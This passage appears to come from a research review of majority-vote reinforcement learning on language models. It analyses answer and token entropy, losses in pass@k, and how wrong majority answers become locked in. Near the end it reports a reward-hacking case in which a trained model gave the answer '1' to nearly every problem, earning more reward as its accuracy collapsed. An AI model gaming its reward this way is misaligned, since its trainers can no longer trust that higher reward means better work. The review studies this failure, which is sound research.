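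### How stable is the majority?

In the same test the majority answer never changed, but the test used 1,024 rollouts, which makes the vote unusually steady. He and colleagues used eight rollouts by default and describe that number as reasonably stable. In the worked example, where the leading answer has probability 0.40 and the correct one 0.30, the correct answer would get more votes than the leading one in 29% of groups of eight, about 15% of groups of 64, and almost no groups of 1,024.

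A chance win can matter a lot if the steps are large. If the correct answer won the first vote and training took a full step at β = 1, its probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.54, and the former leader's would fall to 0.26. With small steps, occasional upsets mostly average out and the leader still pulls ahead. The theorem is therefore best read as describing what happens once one answer has a secure lead.

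When a model trains on many problems at once, an update on one problem can change the probabilities on another. He and colleagues' second test gives some idea of this effect. They generated eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, kept the resulting labels fixed, and made 1,024 updates. The average majority reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 fell to zero. They present this as confirmation that training can reach the closed-form optimum, but that optimum is below 1 for any positive β unless every rollout agreed to begin with. The updates therefore either went past the optimum or used a β too small for the difference to show. Training must also have damaged something else in the model, because a model that only concentrated on its existing majority answers would still solve the problems on which its majority was right.

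### Vote share and answer entropy

Convergence of the majority answer to probability 1 means that answer entropy goes to zero. The two quantities are also linked along the way. He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, prove a bound that they use to select reliable pseudo-labels. No answer has a probability above the largest one, $p_{\max}$, so $\log(1/p_a)$ is at least $\log(1/p_{\max})$ for every answer a. Averaging over the answers gives

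$$H=\sum_a p_a\log\frac{1}{p_a}\ \ge\ \log\frac{1}{p_{\max}}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max}\ge e^{-H}$$

An answer entropy of 0.5 therefore means that the leading answer has a vote share of at least 0.61, and an entropy of 0.1 means a share of at least 0.90. If the entropy is below log 2, about 0.69, the leading answer has more than half the votes. The bound is loose in the middle of the range. After three steps in the worked example, H is 0.34 and the bound is 0.71, while the actual share is 0.93.

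The majority's vote share alone doesn't determine the entropy. If 12 of 16 rollouts agree, H is 0.56 when the other four share one answer and 0.91 when each gives a different one. The bound is also unrelated to correctness, as He, Liu and Sanchez point out, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Why the theorem doesn't predict the loss of reasoning paths

In the limit of Theorem 1, solutions that give the majority answer keep their original weights relative to one another. Suppose that in the worked example, the majority answer's probability of 0.40 is split between a common method at 0.35 and a rare one at 0.05. After three full steps, the common method has probability 0.81 and the rare one 0.12. The rare method's probability has more than doubled, but the ratio between the two is still 7 to 1.

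He and colleagues call the limit a deterministic policy, but only its final answer is deterministic. The entropy of complete solutions splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{solution})=H(\text{answer})+\sum_a p_a\,H(\text{solution}\mid a)$$

The first part goes to zero in the limit, leaving only the variety among the starting model's solutions that reach the majority answer. That variety may be considerable.

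The same equation shows that answer entropy can be a very small part of token entropy. When a model samples at temperature 1, the expected sum of the token entropies along a rollout equals the entropy of complete solutions. For a 500-token solution with an average token entropy of 0.30, that sum is 150, and the initial answer entropy in the worked example would account for only 1.42 of it. If the solutions leading to each answer are about equally varied, removing all the answer entropy would lower the average token entropy from 0.300 to 0.297. A model could therefore converge as the theorem describes without showing entropy collapse on the usual plot of token entropy.

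The theory in EVOL-RL's appendix also doesn't predict that reasoning paths disappear. Zhou and colleagues proved indifference between rewarded solutions, which allows collapse onto one solution but doesn't force it. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that if training with a KL penalty and a fixed anchor converges, options with equal rewards end up with the same relative weights they started with. The result's heading is "Diversity Never Improves with KL regularization", but the proof also implies that diversity among those options doesn't get worse.

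### What gradient steps do differently

These results are about the optimum of an objective. The proof by He and colleagues tracks only the total probability of the majority answer and assumes that the relative proportions of the methods that reach it stay the same. That assumption holds for full steps to the optimum. It generally fails for the small gradient steps used in training because, as Lochab and colleagues explained, a common method receives more of the positive updates.

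Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the continuous version of this effect. They treat each outcome i as an option with its own score, turned into a probability $p_i$ by a softmax, and let training follow the gradient of expected reward exactly:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Here $a_i$, the advantage of outcome i, is its reward minus the current average reward. Even without sampling noise or limits on exploration, if two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more probable one becomes more likely relative to the other.

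Applying the equation to the worked example shows how large the effect is. The table compares full steps with gradient flow when the majority answer reaches 0.93, with the label held fixed.

| | Start | Full steps | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer, common method | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Majority answer, rare method | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Correct answer | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
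| Other answers | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Both processes suppress the correct minority answer about equally, but they differ on the rare method. Under gradient flow, its share of the majority solutions falls from one in eight to fewer than one in 60, even though every solution that used it earned the full reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change these figures, because it scales all the advantages on a problem by the same factor and so affects only the speed.

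Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation. When rewards are equal, the advantage that drives the drift equals the total probability of the unrewarded options. This falls from 0.60 to 0.07 in the example, so the drift slows as the vote approaches unanimity. In a real run, unanimous groups stop it altogether. A KL penalty also changes the objective and therefore the equation, and Sinha and colleagues themselves say that a carefully tuned penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse.

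A fixed anchor works better on some tasks than on others. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. On a task called PantryPlan, with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.3, the trained model scored 0.931 for the diversity of its correct solutions, close to the starting model's 0.91, and its pass@8 was 0.825. On another task, MathIR, the same coefficient cut pass@8 to 0.207, compared with 0.816 for a method that replays earlier correct solutions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds, through theory and experiment, that diversity keeps declining without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

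Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, go further than Sinha and colleagues by allowing solutions to influence each other. They assign two solutions to the same strategy if an update towards one also makes the other more likely and both respond alike to updates on the remaining solutions. This definition seems to track mathematical content, though it doesn't refer to it. When a language model sorted correct MATH-500 solutions by method, solutions with the same method reinforced each other far more than those with different methods. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, GRPO and two of its relatives, DAPO and GSPO, concentrate nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy, as long as test accuracy stays above zero and below 100%.

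That is the opposite of Theorem 1's limit, in which all the strategies that lead to the majority answer remain. The two results are compatible because this one describes gradient updates, while Theorem 1 assumes ideal steps. Huang and colleagues study gold rewards, but with the same update as TTRL. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent concentration when the gap in reward between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β. This doesn't contradict *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, because two strategies that always reach the majority answer earn the same reward.

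### From likely tokens to low token entropy

Token entropy needs its own account, because a model chooses tokens and not whole solutions. The best-known one comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They relate the change in entropy to a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, give the formula for the next-token distribution at one position as

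$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi(v),\ \pi(v)A(v)\big)$$

where v is a possible next token, A(v) is its advantage and η is the learning rate. For the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how the model's scores translate into probabilities, the second term is just A(v). In both versions entropy falls when the tokens that the model already considers likely receive positive advantages, and it rises when unlikely tokens do.

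Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the choice determines the final answer. The vote share will be about 0.8, so the likely token gets an advantage of +0.5 and the unlikely one −2. The covariance is then 0.18, and a step with η = 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.500 to 0.483. If a gold label favoured the unlikely token instead, the advantages would be −0.5 and +2, and the same step would raise the entropy by about the same amount. A majority vote can't raise the entropy this way unless the sample is unrepresentative, because the likely answer becomes the label.

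For final answers this holds in general. Putting the majority-vote advantages into the natural-gradient formula gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}=\sqrt{v(1-v)}\left(\log v-\sum_{a\ne\hat a}\frac{p_a}{1-v}\log p_a\right)$$

where v is now the vote share. The sum is the average log-probability of the other answers. If the majority answer is the most probable one, its own log-probability is at least as high as that average, so the covariance is never negative. A gold label gives the same guarantee only when the correct answer is also the most probable.

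The guarantee doesn't extend to tokens or complete solutions. A majority answer with probability 0.40 might come from 40 different solutions with probability 0.01 each, while a minority answer comes from a single solution with probability 0.30. The vote would then reward improbable solutions and penalise a probable one, which tends to increase the variety of solutions even as answer entropy falls. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) states that, at the level of responses, the model becomes more peaked when high-probability responses tend to receive a reward of 1 and low-probability ones 0. Majority-vote rewards will usually meet this condition, since the model's most likely continuations often reach the winning answer, but they may not meet it on every problem.

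Jin and colleagues separate the effects of rewards and penalties. A positive advantage makes the sampled token more probable and the other tokens less so. Because the model usually samples tokens that are already likely, this tends to concentrate the distribution. For the same reason, a negative advantage, which makes the sampled token less probable, tends to flatten it. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with gold rewards. Token entropy ended at 0.018 with standard GRPO, 0.015 when training only on tokens with advantages of zero or above, and 0.884 when training only on tokens with advantages of zero or below.

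This counts against Chen and colleagues' idea that penalties on dissenting rollouts are the main cause of falling entropy, but it doesn't rule the idea out for voting. A majority vote penalizes answers that are less common than the winner, so the tokens specific to those rollouts are more often unlikely ones. Lowering the probability of an unlikely token sharpens the distribution, as the −2 in the two-token example did. With gold labels, many penalties fall on common mistakes, where the flattening effect should be stronger.

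Researchers disagree about how accurate the covariance formula is. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance matched the measured changes in entropy exactly and stayed mostly positive throughout training. When Jin and colleagues reran the comparison under five training settings, both quantities fluctuated and the correlations between them were generally small. They suspect that the optimiser explains the mismatch, because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent and they trained with AdamW. *LightReasoner* (2025) states the formula as a first-order approximation for a model in which each situation has its own independent set of scores, a condition that no language model meets. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that the estimate unreasonably assumes that different states are equivalent. The formula gives a good reason to expect entropy to fall when the vote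 rewards what the model already prefers, but Jin and colleagues' measurements indicate that it is a poor predictor of how much entropy a given update will remove.

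## Does the model lose solutions it could find before?

The model often loses solutions it could find before. In most published comparisons, majority-vote training makes a single attempt more accurate but lowers the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The loss is largest when a model trains repeatedly on a few hard problems, while some models trained on thousands of problems lose little or even gain. Most of the evidence concerns lost answers, and it is harder to tell whether lines of reasoning also disappear because few studies measure the reasoning itself.

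### Pass@1 rises and pass@16 falls

The most detailed figures come from the TTRL baseline that Zhou and colleagues trained for comparison with EVOL-RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base without answers, in separate runs on the MATH training set, MATH-500 and the 30 problems of AIME 2024. As in the original TTRL, the majority vote used 64 rollouts and the update used 32. They then sampled 32 solutions to every problem in five benchmarks. Each table cell gives pass@1 / pass@16 in percent.

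| Model and benchmark | Before training | Trained on MATH training set | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B on MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 75.4 / 86.9 | 79.3 / 83.2 | 73.8 / 84.5 |
| 4B on AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 16.7 / 16.7 |
| 4B on AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
| 4B on AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 42.5 / 75.2 | 47.6 / 72.0 | 43.6 / 65.8 |
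| 4B on GPQA | 34.4 / 85.6 | 36.5 / 81.4 | 36.2 / 75.9 | 35.1 / 73.5 |
| 8B on MATH-500 | 63.6 / 91.5 | 81.1 / 91.1 | 85.7 / 91.9 | 76.8 / 86.2 |
| 8B on AIME 2024 | 12.0 / 39.4 | 16.7 / 37.6 | 17.7 / 40.1 | 20.0 / 20.0 |
| 8B on AIME 2025 | 8.2 / 30.8 | 15.6 / 35.9 | 16.5 / 34.3 | 11.4 / 25.4 |
| 8B on AMC | 38.7 / 77.6 | 53.6 / 74.0 | 51.1 / 79.1 | 49.5 / 69.1 |
| 8B on GPQA | 34.9 / 88.0 | 38.1 / 77.1 | 43.5 / 84.0 | 38.3 / 74.7 |

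Pass@1 rose in 28 of the 30 comparisons with the starting model. Pass@16 fell in 24, rose in five and stayed the same in one. When the 4B model trained on the MATH training set, its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose by 8 points, but its pass@16 fell by 2.7 points, a net loss equivalent to 13 or 14 of the 500 problems.

The two runs that trained on AIME 2024 ended with equal pass@1 and pass@16 on those problems. On any single problem, pass@16 is higher than pass@1 unless the success rate is 0 or 1. Equal averages therefore mean the model solves each problem either every time or never. The 4B model ended at 16.7%, which is five problems out of 30. It solved those five in all 32 rollouts and produced no correct answer in any of the 800 rollouts on the other 25. Before training, its pass@16 was 32.4%, equivalent to nearly ten problems. The 8B model's pass@16 fell from the equivalent of nearly twelve problems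 to six.

He and colleagues' theorem describes this endpoint. When the model settles on the majority answer to a problem, pass@16 for that problem goes to 1 if the answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. The rise is usually small, because 16 attempts would probably have found a correct majority answer anyway, but the drop can be large. A big rise in pass@16 therefore needs another explanation, such as a skill the model learned on other problems.

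A model's pass@16 can fall even if it can still produce the missing answers. Zhou and colleagues trained at a sampling temperature of 1.0 but evaluated at 0.6, which favours likely tokens. Suppose a correct answer depends on one choice that the model makes with 10% probability. At temperature 1.0, the model finds the answer in 16 attempts 81% of the time. At 0.6, the probability of that choice drops to 2.5%, and the model finds the answer only 33% of the time. Some of the missing answers might therefore return with a higher temperature or more samples.

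### Multiple-choice benchmarks

On GPQA, pass@16 fell by 4 to 13 points in all six comparisons, while pass@1 rose in all six. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25% on pass@1 and 99% on pass@16. The starting models' pass@1 was only about 35%, so much of their high pass@16 probably came from guesses spread over the options. The fall in pass@16 is good evidence that the models' answers became less varied, but weak evidence that they lost any scientific knowledge.

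Zhou and colleagues also tested the 8B model trained on the MATH training set on three broader benchmarks. Pass@4 fell from 74.5 to 73.9 on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and from 54.1 to 53.3 on the graduate-level SuperGPQA. In their table, it rose from 24.0 to 24.1 on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, though they describe this as a slight fall. Pass@1 rose on all three. We can't conclude much from such small changes in pass@4, and four attempts are too few to learn much about answers that were already rare.

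### Other models

The pattern also appears outside Qwen3. When Zhou and colleagues trained OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base on MATH-500, pass@1 rose on all five benchmarks while pass@16 fell on all five. On MATH-500 itself, pass@1 rose from 33.8 to 63.8 and pass@16 fell from 79.8 to 76.4.

Two other papers trained the same three models by majority vote on different problems, which allows a comparison between training sets. Chen and colleagues used the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, with eight rollouts per problem and six passes through the data. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used each benchmark's own questions and 30 passes, with otherwise the same main settings. The table averages pass@k over AIME 2024 and 2025 (k = 16), AMC (k = 8), and MATH-500 and GSM8K (k = 4).

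| Model | Before | After voting on the MATH training set | After voting on each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.3 | 42.2 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.8 | 61.5 | 52.2 |

After training on the benchmarks, all three models had lower pass@k on both AIME sets and AMC, but higher pass@k on GSM8K. The loss of coverage is especially clear in the Llama model's AIME 2024 results, because its average accuracy hardly changed, from 6.9% to 6.7%. Before training, it solved seven of the 30 problems at least once in 16 attempts. Afterwards, it solved only two, both on every attempt.

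After training on the MATH set, the two Qwen models scored higher and the Llama model scored lower. Ye and colleagues report the same figures, and the two papers share an author, so the two sets of results count as one experiment. Ye and colleagues say that when a baseline collapsed late in training, they report the checkpoint that scored best on a validation set, so the Qwen gains may come from models partway through a run.

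Results on newer problems make the gain for Qwen2.5-7B less reassuring. Ye and colleagues tested models on AIME 2026 and two sets from the HMMT student competition, all published after Qwen2.5-7B. Average pass@16 was 6.5% after majority-vote training and 15.2% after training with gold labels. Without a score for the starting model, these results can't show whether majority-vote training made the model lose solutions it could find before.

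### What separates the cases?

Models seem to lose the most solutions when they train many times on a small set of problems. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, training on the 30 AIME problems lowered average pass@16 across the five benchmarks by 10.8 points for the 4B model and 10.4 for the 8B model. Training on the MATH set lowered it by 3.5 and 2.3 points, respectively. Comparing Ye and colleagues' results with Chen and colleagues' suggests the same pattern, although the two studies differed in both the number of passes and the choice of problems.

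The narrowing also spreads to problems outside the training set. After training on AIME 2024, the 4B model's pass@16 fell by 11.5 points on AIME 2025 and by 9.4 on AMC. A theory that treats each problem separately can't explain this, so the model must have learned a more general habit, such as committing early to its most likely approach.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base under nearly opposite conditions. Each update used 256 problems from a pool of about 29,000, and the runs lasted only about 20 updates, too few to go through the pool once. They sampled 64 solutions to each of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After ten updates, pass@64 was 86.2% with majority-vote rewards and 85.5% with gold rewards. This suggests that, early in a run on varied problems, voting reduces coverage no more than gold labels do. The comparison doesn't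 show whether both runs had lost coverage since training began.

Difficulty also matters, because voting on an easy problem usually reinforces the right answer. That would explain the gains on GSM8K, where the three models already got 64–71% of single attempts right. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems during TTRL. On MATH-500, it classed 53.8% of problems as degraded and 0.2% as newly learned for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The figures were 13.8% and 0.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.8% and 0.4% for Qwen3-4B. Lin, Kuai and colleagues attribute the low share of degraded problems for Qwen3-4B to the 74.4% of problems it already answered reliably.

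The ranking of the models is plausible, but the Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the same paper's accuracy results. Lin and colleagues report that TTRL raised that model's pass@1 on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 52.1%. Even if the model always solved the remaining problems, it would have to solve the degraded ones in 11% of attempts to average 52.1%. Either the two figures come from different points in training, or the model got only somewhat worse at many of the "degraded" problems. The count shouldn't be read as the share of problems the model can no longer solve.

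Starting accuracy doesn't explain the exceptions in Zhou and colleagues' table. The 8B model began with a lower pass@1 than the 4B model on MATH-500, but after training on that set, its pass@16 rose on four of the five benchmarks, while the 4B model's fell on all five. The 8B model's largest gain came after training on the MATH training set, when its pass@16 on AIME 2025 rose from 30.8 to 35.9. That is only about one and a half problems out of 30, but pass@1 nearly doubled too, so the model may have really improved by enough to outweigh the narrowing. The larger model may carry over more of what it learns, though two model sizes aren't enough to establish that.

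### Counting distinct answers

The number of different final answers in each group of rollouts measures answer diversity directly and, unlike pass@k, includes wrong answers. Chen and colleagues tracked this count while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH set with eight rollouts per problem. Under majority voting, the count soon fell as the rollouts converged towards a single dominant answer. Ye and colleagues show the same decline, with the average count eventually approaching one, while a run with gold rewards kept a substantially higher count.

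The model settled on one answer per problem, which would be ideal if the answer were right, but it was usually wrong because the model ended up answering "1" to almost everything. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports a run on AIME 2025 in which the majority answer's share approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

The count also helps interpret the earlier table, in which average pass@k for Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose from 49.6 to 52.5 after training on the MATH set. A model that always gives the same answer to a problem must have equal pass@1 and pass@k. But the reported checkpoint scored 2.1% on pass@1 and 23.3% on pass@16 on AIME 2024, so its answers still varied widely. The gain in coverage was therefore measured before the model's answers had converged.

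*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) provides further evidence that some of the answers that disappear are correct. In its TTRL experiments on MATH-500, an exploration bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but lowered pass@1.

### Do lines of reasoning disappear too?

A fall in pass@k means that, for some problems, the model now rarely uses any method that reaches the correct answer. A model can also lose methods without a fall in pass@k. If it drops two of its three working methods, its pass@k can stay at 100%. Counting distinct answers doesn't reveal this loss either.

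Token entropy gives some indirect evidence. In all six of Zhou and colleagues' TTRL runs on the Qwen3 models, token entropy and average response length on the training problems dropped sharply early on, and entropy stayed low for the rest of the run. The accuracy of the majority vote over 16 rollouts rose at first and then levelled off.

Very low token entropy limits the number of possible solutions. With 300 tokens and an average token entropy of 0.01 nats, the entropy of complete solutions is 3 nats, which corresponds to about 20 equally likely texts. With an average of 0.1, it is 30 nats, or about ten trillion texts, though most of those might differ only in wording. Entropy close enough to zero is good evidence that few reasoning paths remain, but a moderate fall is only weak evidence of how many there are.

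Entropy can also rise while answers converge. In Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run, the vote became steadily more concentrated, yet entropy rose sharply after step 15. Between steps 8 and 20, the share of outputs with a readable final answer fell from 84% to 75%. The extra entropy may therefore come from disordered text rather than a wider range of methods.

Ye and colleagues come closest to separating changes in answers from changes in reasoning. They measured how far the trained model had drifted from its reference model on the final-answer tokens and on the reasoning tokens before them. Under majority voting, drift rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. In one example, the model still correctly found that a curve has vertical asymptotes at −2/3 and −1, whose sum is −5/3, but gave a different number as its final answer.

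This suggests that in some runs the answers collapse first. But drift doesn't measure how many methods a model uses, and a model could drop a few uncommon ones while staying close to its reference. A direct test would apply Fu and colleagues' count of strategies to a model before and after majority-vote training, which none of the experiments described here did.

### What shorter responses can show

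Zhou and colleagues treat the fall in response length as a sign that reasoning is becoming less complex. A model may write less because it has stopped checking its work or trying alternatives, but also because it repeats itself less or stops once it has an answer. In Zuo and colleagues' experiment on the easiest MATH-500 problems, solutions shrank by almost three-quarters while accuracy rose by 45 points.

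GRPO's averaging can also shorten solutions. It averages the loss within each rollout first, so each token in a 500-token solution gets twice the weight of a token in a 1,000-token solution with the same advantage. Among rewarded solutions, this favours the shorter ones, even if they all use the same method.

Responses can get longer while entropy falls, so a long response can be almost as predictable as a short one. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on programming problems with label-free rewards. In one run, the entropy of whole solutions fell to near zero while responses grew to about 8,000 tokens. In two other runs, responses shrank to 1,080 and 1,340 tokens.

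The spread of response lengths may be more informative than the average, since a model that varies its approach will probably vary its length too. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compared training on pseudo-labels with training on true labels, both with a reward designed to improve pass@k. The standard deviation of response length stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens with true labels, but dropped to between 400 and 650 with pseudo-labels before pass@k fell. A narrowing spread may therefore be a warning sign, but it doesn't measure the variety of reasoning paths, because different methods can take the same number of tokens and one method can take many or few.

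## When does the model settle on a wrong answer?

Majority-vote training usually settles on a wrong answer when that answer was the model's most likely one from the start. It can also happen by chance, if a wrong answer wins a few early votes and training then makes it the most likely. In a long run on many problems, the model can eventually give the same wrong answer to nearly every question.

### How a wrong answer gains votes

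*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a wrong answer wins the vote, becomes more likely, and then wins the next vote by a larger margin, which makes it harder to overturn. The paper calls the result "false-popular mode collapse".

The same cycle also strengthens correct answers, as the convergence theorem would predict. He et al. observed this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. On 22 problems, the model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

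### Sampling error and preference error

A majority label can be wrong because the sample was unlucky or because the model prefers a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for a problem with only two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a rollout is correct, and let the number of votes m be odd. B is 1 if the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, and 0 otherwise. V is the chance that the sample's majority differs from the model's more frequent answer. The chance of a wrong label is then

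$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V, \qquad V \le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

If the model's most likely answer is correct, U equals V and approaches zero as the number of votes grows. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, U equals 1 − V. The label is then right only when the majority answer in the sample differs from the model's most likely answer, which becomes rarer with more votes.

| Probability of the correct answer | Wrong label with 15 votes | Wrong label with 63 votes |
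|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 34.6% | 21.2% |
| 0.45 | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| 0.40 | 78.7% | 95% |
| 0.30 | 95.0% | over 99.9% |

The first two rows differ by only ten points in the model's accuracy, but extra rollouts help in one case and hurt in the other. The lower rows show why a false majority is hard to overturn. Once training has lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.45 to 0.30, that answer wins only one majority vote in 20 with 15 rollouts and almost none with 63.

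Sampling error also shrinks slowly when the two answers are almost equally likely. At ρ = 0.55, reducing it to 5% takes about 270 votes. The exponential bound is loose here, since with 63 votes it only limits the error to at most 73%.

Real mathematics problems have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win with less than half the votes. The distinction between the two errors still holds, though. With enough votes, the share of wrong labels in a dataset approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

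Wang and colleagues analyse one vote at a time, with the model held fixed. During training, however, a wrong answer that wins a vote by chance becomes more probable, and repeated wins can make it the model's preferred answer. Suppose that each majority vote raises or lowers the probability of the correct answer by five points, depending on which answer wins. A problem that starts at 0.55 then ends on the wrong answer about 20% of the time with 15 sampled answers per vote and 11% with 63. If each vote moves the probability by only one point, the figure for 15 samples drops to about 4%, because correct votes have more chance to offset the occasional wrong ones before the model comes to prefer the wrong answer.

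### Do more rollouts help?

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether sampling more answers per problem makes training more stable. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC with 16, 32 and 64 votes per problem. More votes made the labels steadier, and accuracy rose more smoothly. But when He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for a full pass through the data.

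Both results are plausible. The model in the first experiment got 46.8% of its AMC attempts right before training, so steadier votes probably favoured the correct answer on many problems. The model in the second experiment is much weaker, scoring 20.8% on AMC according to Ye and colleagues, so steadier votes would more often have favoured a wrong answer.

He and colleagues suggest that more rollouts amplify the majority signal, but the amplification factor in their theory, $e^{1/\beta}$, doesn't depend on the number of rollouts. Larger groups do keep training active for longer because they are less often unanimous. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time, 66% of groups of eight are unanimous, compared with 19% of groups of 32.

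Ye and colleagues found that the number of rollouts had almost no effect on average benchmark scores. In a variant of GRPO that doesn't train on the answer tokens, the scores were 34.4 with 8 rollouts, 34.7 with 16 and 34.4 with 64. Each step took five times as long with 64 rollouts as with 8.

### Harder problems

Preference errors are more common on hard problems. Liao and colleagues found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with benchmark difficulty. Training then widens the accuracy gap between easy and hard questions. Before TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 22.3% on the hardest. Afterwards it scored 95.0% and 47.0%, respectively.

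Starting accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the outcome, perhaps because the model failed differently on the two levels. Attempts that share a common misconception add votes to the same wrong answer, while attempts that run out of tokens before answering don't add votes to any particular wrong answer.

The AIME 2025 run in which agreement approached 100% and accuracy fell to zero is an extreme case. Wang and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had answered only 0.8% of its attempts at the 30 problems correctly and so had almost no accuracy to lose. Nearly every label was wrong throughout, so rising agreement could only strengthen wrong answers. All four label-free methods in the comparison collapsed on this benchmark.

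Such failures were the exception in that study. Across five models and six benchmarks, the TTRL baseline finished above the starting model in 23 of 30 cases, finished below it in four and collapsed in three. Wang and colleagues scored the final checkpoint rather than the best one, so these results include any late declines.

The largest drop outside the three collapses was on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. These questions have up to ten options, so a model that always chose the same letter would score about the same.

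### The extinction window

On some problems, the correct answer gets votes early in training and later disappears. Lin and colleagues call this early period the "correct-answer extinction window". They tracked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the MATH-500 problems that it ended up getting wrong or doing worse on. The correct answer's share of the votes on these problems fell from about 58% at first to almost zero by the last third of the run.

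The majority-vote answer changed often early in training and then settled. While it was still changing, 41.1% of the model's samples were correct, compared with only 3.3% after it settled. The early phase lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems. Lin and colleagues see the best opportunity to intervene on problems that the model initially solves in 30–70% of attempts. When the model almost never or almost always succeeds, different answers hardly compete for the majority.

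Part of the measured decline comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the problems. A group selected for ending badly would have looked better earlier even if results merely fluctuated. But pure fluctuation should also have produced many improvements, and Lin and colleagues found far fewer newly learned problems than degraded ones. The two categories aren't exact opposites, though, because "learned" covers only problems that the model couldn't solve at first.

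A wrong answer with more than half the samples can still lose its lead, although Lin and colleagues describe it as irreversibly locked in. At a probability of 0.55, it loses 34.6% of majority votes over 15 rollouts, and a few losses could reverse its lead. It becomes very hard to dislodge at higher shares, which fits Lin and colleagues' observation that degraded problems rarely recovered.

Wang and colleagues found much less damage with the same model and benchmark. By the end of their training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of the problems that its initial majority vote had got right. They used a different method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected rollouts and replays earlier unanimous solutions to limit forgetting. Without the replay, label accuracy gradually declined and final accuracy was 56.3% instead of 58.4%. The extent of extinction therefore depends on the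 training method as well as the model and the problems.

### How "1" became the answer to everything

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gave an early account of failure in longer runs, and He and colleagues cite it for its analysis of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at the task. Ye and colleagues recorded a clear example while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH training set.

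The model's average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The reward apparently includes a point for giving a readable answer, so the maximum is 2. Over the last 50 steps, almost every rollout gave the answer "1". About 2.4% of the training problems have that answer, which accounts for all the remaining accuracy.

A false majority on one problem doesn't explain why the same answer took over the others. Ye and colleagues attribute the spread to shared weights. They model the final answer as a choice among options, each with a score that includes a general preference $b_k$ for answer k on every problem. One group changes this preference in proportion to

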